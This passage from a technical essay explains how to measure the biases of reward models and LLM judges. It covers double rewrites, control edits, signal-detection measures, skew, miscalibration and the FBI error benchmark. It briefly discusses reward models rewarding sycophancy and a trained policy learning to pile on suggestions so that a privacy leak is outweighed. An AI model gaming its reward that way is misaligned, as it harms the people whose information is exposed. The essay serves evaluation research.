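The proof that this works divides a response into three parts. $W$ is the attribute under test. $Z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. The Greek letter $\xi$ (xi) stands for everything the rewriter might alter by accident, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues then make two assumptions:

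- **Direction does not matter.** After any rewrite, $\xi$ is a fresh draw from the same distribution, whether the rewriter was adding the attribute or removing it.
- **Effects add up.** The score is a sum, $A(W,Z) + B(\xi)$, so a side change is worth the same number of points with or without the attribute.

Suppose the original lacks the attribute and has accidental features $\xi_0$. The rewrite that adds the attribute has $\xi_1$, and the rewrite that removes it again has $\xi_2$. Comparing the version that has the attribute with the original gives

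$$[A(1,Z) - A(0,Z)] + [B(\xi_1) - B(\xi_0)]$$

Comparing it with the other rewrite gives

$$[A(1,Z) - A(0,Z)] + [B(\xi_1) - B(\xi_2)]$$

In both lines, the first bracket is the effect we want. In the comparison of two rewrites, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, so $B(\xi_1)$ and $B(\xi_2)$ have the same average and the second bracket averages to zero. In the comparison with the original, $\xi_0$ may be very different from $\xi_1$, and using more responses does not remove the error.

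For example, suppose that leaking an address lowers the score by 0.5 points, correcting the spelling raises it by 0.3, and a badly spelled original scores 2.0. The rewrite with the leak scores 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, and the rewrite without it scores 2.3. Comparing the rewrite with the leak to the original gives an effect of −0.2 for the leak, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct −0.5.

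Unintended changes can cancel out, even strange ones. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a review start with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When they asked it to rewrite the result so that it no longer started with a vowel, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites include the invented break-up, so it should not affect the difference between their scores.

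Even a rewriter that makes the same mistake every time can fail the requirement of a fresh draw. If it drops one useful detail in each rewrite, the first rewrite is missing one detail and the second is missing two, so the losses don't cancel. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions, showing that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate in at least some cases.

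### Experiments with RATE

Reber and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. After another rewrite to restore the initial vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect.

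The same happened over the whole set of reviews. As the researchers added more typos, the naive comparison of groups and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

A single rewrite did much better in the researchers' experiment with the film-review classifier. Its estimate of the effect of length was close to zero, although, unlike RATE's, it became more negative as the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. As the researchers made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the naive estimate rose, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, with RATE's varying less. The true effect is unknown, so the experiment shows only that RATE's estimate was stable.

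RATE's estimates for leading reward models led Reber and colleagues to suspect that length bias is mostly an artefact. They compared two of these models, FsfairX and one that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several of FsfairX's supposed biases, including length. By RATE's estimates, the length correction achieved less than it had seemed to, and the newer model may accidentally penalise complexity.

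Later work suggests that length bias is real but differs between reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote each response twice, and the scorers they tested preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. They measured how often five reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, first with correct answers averaging 171 words and then with wordier versions of the same answers averaging 477.

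All five models were sensitive to length. An older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy, but several newer ones did worse, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' results to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for long answers. The researchers made the wordy versions with a single rewrite, so unintended changes to other qualities may account for part of the difference. Averaging results across models could hide biases in opposite directions.

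### Does RATE suit inserted defects?

A rewriter can easily change a review's first letter or length and then change it back. Defects such as false claims and harmful advice are harder to add and remove in matching ways.

Suppose a response correctly says that a small museum opened in 1962. The rewriter changes the year to 1957, and we then ask it to remove the false claim. If the rewriter can't supply the right year, it may write that the museum opened "some decades ago". The first rewrite has a precise but false date, and the second has no date. If falsehood lowers the reward by 0.5 and a precise date raises it by 0.2, RATE estimates the effect of falsehood as −0.3 instead of −0.5. This breaks the assumption about direction, because the rewriter loses detail only when it removes the false claim.

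If a rule or a careful editor changes only the year, the original is a better comparison than a second rewrite. Comparing the original with the edited version gives −0.5, and there is no side change to correct, so rewriting again can only introduce an error.

Rewrites of harmful passages can fail in the other direction. A language model trained to be safe may add a warning or suggest checking the law first when asked to add advice that would endanger a neighbour. A warning would serve no purpose when the model removes the advice, so the side change again depends on the direction of the rewrite. If the harm lowers the score by 0.8 and the warning raises it by 0.2, RATE gives −0.6 instead of −0.8. The comparison with the original also gives −0.6, because the warning appears only in the harmful version.

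If the rewriter makes the advice itself milder, RATE measures the effect of a milder harm than the one the tester meant to study. Neither assumption about side changes helps, because the rewriter has not inserted the intended defect. If the rewriter refuses altogether, RATE measures nothing useful.

The assumption that effects add up can fail even when the rewriter makes identical side changes in both directions. For example, the rewriter might always make the text clearer. This may raise the score of a harmless response but could lower the score of a harmful one, because clear instructions for hurting someone are more dangerous. Clarity then changes the two scores by different amounts, so its effect doesn't cancel. A similar problem arises if a reward model gives its minimum score to any response with a leaked medical record, however well written the response is.

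The ratings by He and colleagues give some reason to doubt that additions and removals are equally clean, at least with a plain instruction. But a lower rating doesn't show how much the score would change. A tester using RATE for a defect should read both rewrites to check that they differ only in that defect.

### Control edits

A tester can use a control edit instead of rewriting twice. The tester adds a classmate's home address to one copy of a response, adds a harmless sentence of the same length at the same place in another copy, and compares the two.

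Let $R_0$ be the original's score and $\tau$ the effect of exposing private information. Let $s$ be the effect of everything the two insertions share, such as added length and an interruption to the text. Each sentence also has features of its own, such as how useful its content is, and $u$ is their effect. If all of these effects add up, then

$$R_{\text{leak}} = R_0 + \tau + s + u_{\text{leak}}$$

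$$R_{\text{control}} = R_0 + s + u_{\text{control}}$$

and the difference is

$$R_{\text{leak}} - R_{\text{control}} = \tau + (u_{\text{leak}} - u_{\text{control}})$$

The original's score and the shared effects disappear, but any difference between the contents of the two sentences remains.

Suppose the original scores 3.10, the leak lowers the score by 0.50, the extra words raise it by 0.12 and the interruption lowers it by 0.20. The leaking copy scores 2.52, which is 0.58 below the original. The control copy scores 3.02, so the difference between the copies is the correct −0.50. But if the control sentence gives the address of the school's alumni office, it may help the user and add 0.15 to the control copy's score. The difference then becomes −0.65, which exaggerates the penalty for the leak. If the home address is equally useful and also adds 0.15, the two increases cancel and the difference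 returns to −0.50.

Control edits avoid the need to remove a defect cleanly, but they require two matching insertions. If a language model writes both and adds a warning only to the harmful one, the result will also include the warning's effect. Testers can avoid this by using the same sentence pattern for both insertions.

Like RATE, control edits rely on effects that add up. If the reward model gives points for extra words only when a response has no leak, the leaking copy scores 2.40 and the difference is −0.62. That is still the correct difference between adding this private detail and adding this harmless one, but it cannot be divided into a penalty for the leak and an effect of length.

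In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much a control can change a conclusion, though they edited prompts rather than scored responses. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1% of cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases, the first result would have suggested that the model was sensitive to gender.

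In most of their comparisons, Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text as the targeted edit. When they used this method to revisit a medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With the same method, they still found clear gender bias when language models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

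By this standard, the added label in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* is a weak control. The label adds a new line at the top of the response, while the error usually changes a character or a word further down. If the error changes 796 to 797, a closer control would be to change 796 to 796.0, which keeps the value the same.

Whether an edit can serve as a control also depends on what the scorer is meant to assess. Chen and colleagues point out that more formal wording should affect a judgement of tone but not a judgement of whether a claim is supported. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it can serve as a control, since changing "some" to "all" can matter more than rewriting a paragraph. In their main comparison, judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of control edits and changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered how well the evidence supported the claim.

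## How to read a change in score

Suppose a tester adds a classmate's home address to one copy of a response and a matching harmless sentence to another, and the copy with the address scores 0.5 lower. The reward model has penalized the leak, as it should. It is harder to tell whether the penalty is the right size, because 0.5 may be severe on one reward model's scale and trivial on another's.

A scorer can react to an edit even when the average effect is zero, because the edit may raise half the scores by 0.5 and lower the other half by 0.5. A judge may also give different scores to the same text. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges' ratings fluctuate with the random seed. A tester should therefore score some unchanged responses several times to measure how much the scores vary without an edit.

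The size of a change in score matters even when its direction is right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective rightly includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. But if the objective gives too much weight to the number of meals, the plan that scores highest sacrifices satisfaction completely.

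### Reward models with different scales

Fein and colleagues used five reward models to score the responses in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard benchmark. For each model, they report the average gap in score between the responses labeled better and those labeled worse. The gap was 0.005 for the oldest model and 20.22 for one of the newest. A second model from the same family as the newer one, which differed only in the language model it started from, had a gap of 3.65.

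We can't take large score gaps literally as probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 20 means about one annotator in 500 million would choose the lower-scoring response, but none of the five reward models picked the right response more than 89.4% of the time.

The training penalty helps explain why reward models score on different scales. If a reward model scores the preferred response in a pair 2 points higher than the other, its penalty is 0.127. Doubling every score widens the gap to 4 and cuts the penalty to 0.018 without changing the ranking. A reward model that ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly can therefore keep reducing the penalty by stretching its scale. How far the scale stretches depends on when and how the developer stops it.

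To compare reward models, a tester can divide the average change by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how much they usually vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average change in score}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

Reber and colleagues report each effect divided by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores, a measure called Cohen's d. If one reward model subtracts 0.5 for a leak and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, while another subtracts 5 and has a standard deviation of 10, the standardised effects are −2 and −0.5. The model with the smaller raw penalty therefore penalises a leak more heavily relative to the spread of its scores.

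When a change in score is expressed in standard deviations, its size depends on which scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. Some prompts get higher scores than others, whatever the response. If the standard deviation is 4 points across the whole test but only 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, a 1-point penalty is a quarter of a standard deviation by the first measure and two standard deviations by the second. The second figure is more useful for best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt.

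Fein and colleagues found that an earlier correction for length reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Among the 64 candidate responses to each prompt, however, the average correlation was 0.116 with the correction, slightly higher than the 0.10 without any correction.

Dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes themselves measures how consistent the changes are. If a leak lowers every score by between 0.009 and 0.011, the result is enormous because the penalty barely varies, even though the penalty may be far too small to affect which response wins.

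### Ties

Reward models return decimals, so two different texts rarely get exactly the same score. Judges usually return whole numbers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a judge as forming a continuous impression of a response and then reporting the band it falls into.

A judge can notice a defect every time and still give most of the edited copies the same rating as their originals if the rating scale is coarse. For example, a judge's impressions might be spread evenly over a range of 5 units, which a five-point scale divides into equal bands. If a defect lowers every impression by 0.3 units, the rating falls only when the original impression was less than 0.3 above one of the four boundaries between bands, which happens in 4 × 0.3 / 5 = 24% of cases. A three-point scale over the same range has only two boundaries, so the rating falls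 in 12% of cases.

In practice, judges often give two responses the same score. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses on different scales. Two randomly chosen responses tied 50–58% of the time when the judges could only accept or reject, 24–30% of the time on a five-point scale, and 10–14% of the time on a scale from 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores and mostly chose multiples of five. An original and its edited copy are much more alike than two random responses, so they probably tie more often.

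Counting ties as misses can make a judge seem unable to tell which response is better. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that one judge, Llama 70B, scored the better of two responses strictly higher on a five-point scale in only 50.1% of pairs. It scored the better response higher or equal in 92.6%, so 42.5% of the pairs were ties. If a developer breaks ties at random, the better response still wins half of them. In the imaginary case above, the original would win 24% + 38% = 62% of comparisons. Testers should report the share of ties separately so that readers can make this calculation.

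Testers can avoid most ties by using the probabilities the judge assigns to each rating. If a judge gives a 70% probability to a rating of 4 and 30% to 3, the expected rating is 3.7. When an edit changes these probabilities to 55% and 45%, the expected rating falls to 3.55, although 4 is still the most likely rating. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) analyses ratings as coarse versions of an underlying continuous distribution.

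A longer scale doesn't always help. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

When a judge chooses between the original and the edited copy, the order in which they appear may affect the choice. When Gondara and colleagues asked three judges to compare a response with itself, two called it a tie at least 95.8% of the time. The third did so only 42.3% of the time and tended to favour whichever copy came first. A tester should therefore present each pair in both orders and count a detection only if the judge prefers the original both times.

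### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of harmful edits that lower the score or, for a judge that compares two responses, lead it to prefer the original. The false-alarm rate is the share of control edits that the scorer wrongly penalises. The table shows invented results for three scorers, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 control edits.

| Scorer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
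|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced | 80% | 10% |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% |

The harsh scorer has the highest detection rate, but it marks down almost any change, including the addition of a harmless sentence. A lower score from it is therefore weak evidence that a response contains a leak. A test has to include harmless edits as well as harmful ones to detect this problem.

Harshness here means penalising edits, not giving low scores in general. A judge that takes two points off every response also takes them off the original, so the difference between the original and the edited version stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of judges that mark essays, found that general severity mattered when people used the scores themselves. It could not show that severity changed which judges ranked best.

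A scorer can also penalise a harmful edit for an irrelevant reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore uses the judge's stated reason to decide how to count an objection. A reward model gives no reasons, so testers have to rely on control edits that closely match the harmful ones.

Almost any change to a response slightly moves a reward model's decimal score, so about half of all harmless edits may lower it. A tester can ignore falls below a threshold such as 0.1, but the share of edits counted as lowering the score then depends on that threshold. Raising it makes the same reward model look more lenient.

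### Separating discernment from harshness

Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of human perception, separates how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise from how readily the observer reports one. Imagine plotting how far the score falls after each control edit and after each harmful edit. If the results form two bell curves of equal width, d-prime (written $d'$) is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

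$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

For the harsh scorer, $d'$ is 1.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so it barely distinguishes harmful edits from harmless ones. The balanced scorer has a $d'$ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The lenient scorer's $d'$ is almost as high, at 2.05, even though it misses half the defects. The criterion is 1.03 for the lenient scorer, 0.22 for the balanced one and −1.46 for the harsh one. A developer could lower the lenient scorer's threshold to detect more defects, but no change of threshold would make the harsh scorer good at distinguishing the two kinds of edit.

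The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of detections or false alarms and 1 to the number of edits. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. After the correction, a perfect score gives a lower $d'$ on a smaller test. For example, 100 detections out of 100 become 99.5%, for which $z$ is 2.58, while 20 out of 20 become 97.6%, for which $z$ is 1.98.

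Harmful edits may also vary more in their effects than control edits, since some defects are glaring and others subtle. If so, the two curves have different widths, and $d'$ changes with the threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. This measure assumes nothing about the shape of the two original curves, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful edit lowers the score more than a randomly chosen control edit. A value of 0.5 means no discernment. If both original curves were bell-shaped and equally wide, the harsh scorer's value would be about 0.60 and the balanced scorer's about 0.93.

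*Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, by Zihan Chen, Lei Zheng and colleagues (2026), reports that real judges became harsher. Five judges had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or violated one. The judges always saw a customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about its supposed checks.

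When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the judges detected 99% of the errors without an account of the checks and 100% with a detailed one. But the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. One judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 98% with a detailed one.

The decision criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, while $d'$ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The rise in $d'$ means little, because at a detection rate of 100% its value depends on the correction. But 98.1% of the detections named the criterion the recommendation violated, so the judges were not succeeding merely by rejecting everything.

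The researchers calculate that the stricter threshold's extra false alarms are worth accepting only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Skew and miscalibration

A tester can check whether a score changes in the right direction by comparing the reward model's preferences with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They wrote or collected 100 questions for each attribute and used the RATE method of rewriting twice to produce two answers to each question, one with more of the attribute than the other. Three people then judged which answer was better, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness answers themselves because the task required expertise in language processing.

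Their first measure, skew, is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the answer with more of the attribute. If $\Delta s_i$ is that answer's lead in pair $i$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0)$$

The second measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority disagree. If $h_i$ is 1 when the majority prefers the answer with more of the attribute and 0 otherwise, then

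$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\mathbb{I}(\Delta s_i > 0) - h_i\right|$$

A scorer can match people's skew and still disagree with them about every pair. If people prefer the longer answer in the first 50 pairs and the scorer prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%. Neither measure accounts for the size of the score difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

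The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vague answer in about 61%. For both vagueness and jargon, the models' choice differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs. A scorer that always chose the answer with less jargon would have differed from the majority in only 20.9% of the jargon pairs.

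The reward models most strongly preferred lists, choosing them in 89.5% of pairs. People chose lists about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, whereas people chose it in about half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the response that annotators had rejected. They retrained the reward models on these new pairs to prefer the response that annotators had chosen. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

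Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.7 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.0. For length, it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, but the intervals for both also include zero.

A reward model may learn nothing about jargon from the corrected pairs. Annotators had already rejected the response that GPT-4o altered, so the model may rank the pair correctly because of the difference that was already there. If each pair were instead two copies of the same response, one with jargon and one without, jargon would be the only difference the model could use.

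### A required order

Fein and colleagues state in advance how a reward model should rank four kinds of answer to a factual question. If it is capable of answering the question, a correct answer should score at least as high as the same answer with a hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Both should score at least as high as an incorrect answer, and an incorrect answer should score at least as high with a hedge as without one:

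$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

$C$ stands for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one, and $U$ for an added expression of uncertainty. The researchers tested this order on four sets of questions covering school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

Hedging the correct answer but not the wrong one lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the oldest model to 30.6 for one of the newer ones. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

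The models usually penalised hedges on wrong answers too. Skywork-Llama-8B scored wrong mathematics answers higher with a hedge than without one in only 0.7% of cases. A reward model like this would encourage false confidence, although the test used only a few fixed phrases and other hedges might have a smaller effect.

The size of a penalty matters as well as its sign. Suppose a reward model gives a direct correct answer 3.0, subtracts 1.2 for hedging and subtracts 0.8 for an error. Both penalties have the right sign if we accept that a direct correct answer is better than a hedged one. But the hedged correct answer scores 1.8 and the confident wrong answer scores 2.2, so the model ranks the wrong answer above the correct one.

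Length can have the same effect. Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model may take length into account, as long as it doesn't choose a wrong answer because the correct one is wordier. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that penalise length too much, chose the correct mathematics answer 81.2% of the time when it was short but only 56.2% when it was wordy. The oldest model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was wordy.

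### People's preferences or a stated norm

Bharadwaj and colleagues use people's preferences as the standard, while Fein and colleagues use a rule. The same behaviour can count as a fault under one standard but not the other.

Comparing scorers with people can keep a tester from mistaking a reasonable preference for a bias. A tester who assumed that lists should make no difference would call a skew of 89.5% a serious fault, but people liked the lists too. People can also judge whether a list suits the question, which a general rule may not do. Their preferences can provide a standard for how much a score should change, as well as in which direction.

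*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared the quality scores, from 0 to 100, that people and language models gave to the same 64 items, which contained different kinds of error. In one condition, people scored items with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than items with a wrong age, while GPT-4o scored them 2 points higher. Both penalised a wrong gender more than a wrong age, by about 28 points for people and about 9 for GPT-4o. Checking only whether errors lower the score would not reveal these differences.

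People's preferences are a poor standard if people are indifferent. Human majorities chose the sycophantic answer in about half of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs. If the share is exactly half, a scorer that always prefers the sycophantic answer and one that never prefers it both have a miscalibration of 50%. Agreement with these raters therefore can't show which scorer is better.

The individual raters hardly agreed with each other either. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a vote of two to one as 67%. After they removed ties and fully split votes, the average for sycophancy was 74.1%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, since they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. Raters could also answer "tie", which would lower the average expected by chance somewhat, but there is still little sign of a shared preference in the votes.

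The rise in miscalibration for sycophancy after retraining is not clearly a failure. The reward models became less likely to prefer flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection because, even before retraining, the models preferred flattery less often than people did. Someone who thinks flattery should never earn extra points would call it progress.

People may also care about something the score is not meant to measure. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scorer based on a language model for assessments in which spelling is usually irrelevant. Spelling mistakes had no noticeable effect on its scores until they affected more than 30% of characters. In earlier studies, human raters had given noticeably different scores to texts with and without spelling mistakes, but the scorer's disagreement with people is a success here because spelling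 usually shouldn't affect the score.

A stated norm is most useful when raters can't recognise a defect, such as a false date, or aren't the ones it harms. A rater who imagines being the user may welcome a response that reveals a classmate's home address, although the classmate would not. Fein and colleagues also use a norm to test for sycophancy. They chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models preferred the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases, when under the norm the rate should be 0%.

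Someone still has to choose and defend the norm for ranking responses. Fein and colleagues rank a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged one, but the hedged answer may be more honest if the language model was guessing. People may also agree on what a response contains but disagree on how much it matters.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes. After the researchers excluded two judges with a strong order bias, judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on which response had more of an attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. The researchers also ran a small study with seven people, using pairs picked because the judges disagreed about them. The people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

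A tester can ask people whether an edit made a response vaguer or exposed private information, then use a norm to decide whether the score should fall. A norm against leaking an address is easier to defend than one about bulleted lists, because much of what we want to know about lists is whether people like them.

### How much benefit offsets a defect

A penalty is easier to interpret when you compare it with how much the same reward model adds for something good. An exchange-rate test varies a defect and a benefit together to find how much benefit offsets the defect. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an exchange rate as how much of one outcome an agent will give up for another. In its example, an agent that values one unit of environmental benefit at two tokens is indifferent between keeping the two tokens and delivering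 the unit.

To apply this to the classmate example, a tester could write versions of the response with different numbers of useful suggestions, each with and without the home address. The scores below are invented.

| Useful suggestions added | Without the address | With the address |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The leak always lowers the score by 0.5, so an ordinary test would give a detection rate of 100%. But each suggestion adds 0.2, so 2.5 suggestions offset the leak. A leaking response with three suggestions scores 3.1, which is higher than the 3.0 for a clean response with none.

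This number doesn't depend on the reward model's scale. If we multiply every score by 10, the leak lowers the score by 5 points, each suggestion raises it by 2, and the exchange rate is still 2.5. Testers can therefore compare it between reward models, as long as they use the same suggestions for each. For a judge that chooses between two responses, the tester can add suggestions to the leaking one until the judge chooses it half the time.

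A single rate describes the whole table only because every suggestion adds the same amount to the score. If the first suggestion adds 0.3, the second 0.1 and later ones almost nothing, the leak may outweigh any number of suggestions. Suggestions may also add less once the response contains an address. A tester should therefore score the combinations, since dividing one average effect by another can give the wrong answer.

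Cao and colleagues estimate something similar without editing responses, by fitting weights on the 87 attributes to predict each judge's overall choices. By this method, Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness. But attributes often occur together in ordinary responses, so the weights may not show what would happen if only one attribute changed.

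Judging whether an exchange rate between two qualities is right still requires a standard. If correct answers must score above hedged ones, and hedged ones above wrong ones, then a hedge must never lower the score more than an error does. Some people would say that no number of suggestions makes up for leaking a home address. A reward model that adds points for each suggestion and subtracts a fixed amount for a leak cannot meet that standard, and a policy could learn during training to add enough suggestions to outweigh the penalty.

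## Tests with factual, reasoning and instruction errors

False dates, arithmetic errors and ignored instructions are convenient defects for a test because a person can usually confirm that the edited answer is worse. In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues used such mistakes to build a large early test of judges, named FBI for "finding blind spots" with an "interpretable" checklist. Its best-known result is that judges missed more than half of the errors. The study also included control edits, and accounting for them changes which way of prompting the judges looks best.

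### How FBI worked

GPT-4-Turbo, at the time one of the strongest language models, answered 500 prompts that called for long-form writing, factual knowledge, following instructions, or reasoning. It then altered its own answers in 22 ways. For example, it replaced Poland with London, changed the formula πr² to 2πr, or left out part of what the user asked for.

Seventeen graduate students compared the altered answers with the originals, using a tool that highlighted the differences. They accepted an edit as harmful only if they thought the altered answer deserved a lower score, and they corrected edits that had not worked. The final set has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain errors and 516 are control edits. Some control edits are alterations that the students considered harmless. The others are paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and people checked a sample of them.

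The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to evaluate text. The researchers used them in three ways:

- **Scoring one answer at a time.** The judge detects an error if it gives the altered answer a lower score than the original.
- **Comparing two answers.** The judge detects an error if it chooses the original over the altered answer in both orders.
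- **Scoring with a reference.** The judge reads the altered answer with the original beside it, and detects an error if it gives less than full marks.

The table shows the share of errors that GPT-4-Turbo detected under four of the eleven sets of instructions. The last column gives the share of control edits for which GPT-4-Turbo changed its score or verdict or, when given a reference, gave less than full marks.

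| Instructions | Writing | Facts | Instructions followed | Reasoning | Control edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain and score | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
| Explain and score, with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |
| Compare, with rules and a stated aspect | 36% | 58% | 39% | 68% | 28% |
| Score with a reference | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |

GPT-4-Turbo detected reasoning errors most often, but its detection rate varied widely within each group of errors. When it explained its score without a rubric, it marked down 90% of answers that had become incoherent, but only 25% of those with events in the wrong order and 20% of those with spelling mistakes. In reasoning problems, it detected 86% of numbers miscopied from the question but only 56% of wrong final answers that followed correct working.

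Adding incorrect assumptions about what the user wanted often made the judge favor an answer. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo make these edits and later compare the two versions using rules and a stated aspect. It preferred the altered answer in 65 of 81 cases and the original in two. The detection rate alone would count these 65 cases as misses, the same as ties.

The judge sometimes mentioned a mistake in its explanation without lowering its score. In one condition, GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to look for made-up content, and it failed to lower its score for 356 factual errors. A second language model found that the explanation mentioned some mistake in 111 of these cases. The mistake may not always have been the inserted one, but a developer who used only the scores would have missed this information.

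### The rubric and the false alarms

GPT-4-Turbo detected 46% of factual errors without the rubric and 27% with it. But the rubric also made control edits less likely to change the score it gave: 4% of them did, compared with 29% without the rubric.

These rates are enough to calculate d-prime, the measure of how well a judge tells harmful edits from harmless ones, whatever its threshold:

$$d'_{\text{no rubric}} = z(0.46) - z(0.29) = -0.10 + 0.55 = 0.45$$

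$$d'_{\text{rubric}} = z(0.27) - z(0.04) = -0.61 + 1.75 = 1.14$$

By this measure, GPT-4-Turbo distinguished factual errors from harmless changes much better with the rubric. It also did better with the rubric on the other three groups of errors. For reasoning errors, d-prime rose from 1.23 to 2.19.

These figures are approximate. Doddapaneni and colleagues pooled the control edits from all kinds of prompt, so the false-alarm rate for answers about facts may differ from 29% or 4%. They also counted every control edit that changed the score as a false alarm, though some of those scores may have risen. If only half of the score changes without a rubric were decreases, the false-alarm rate would be 14.5% and d-prime would be 0.96, still below 1.14. The ranking would reverse only if the rate were under about 11%.

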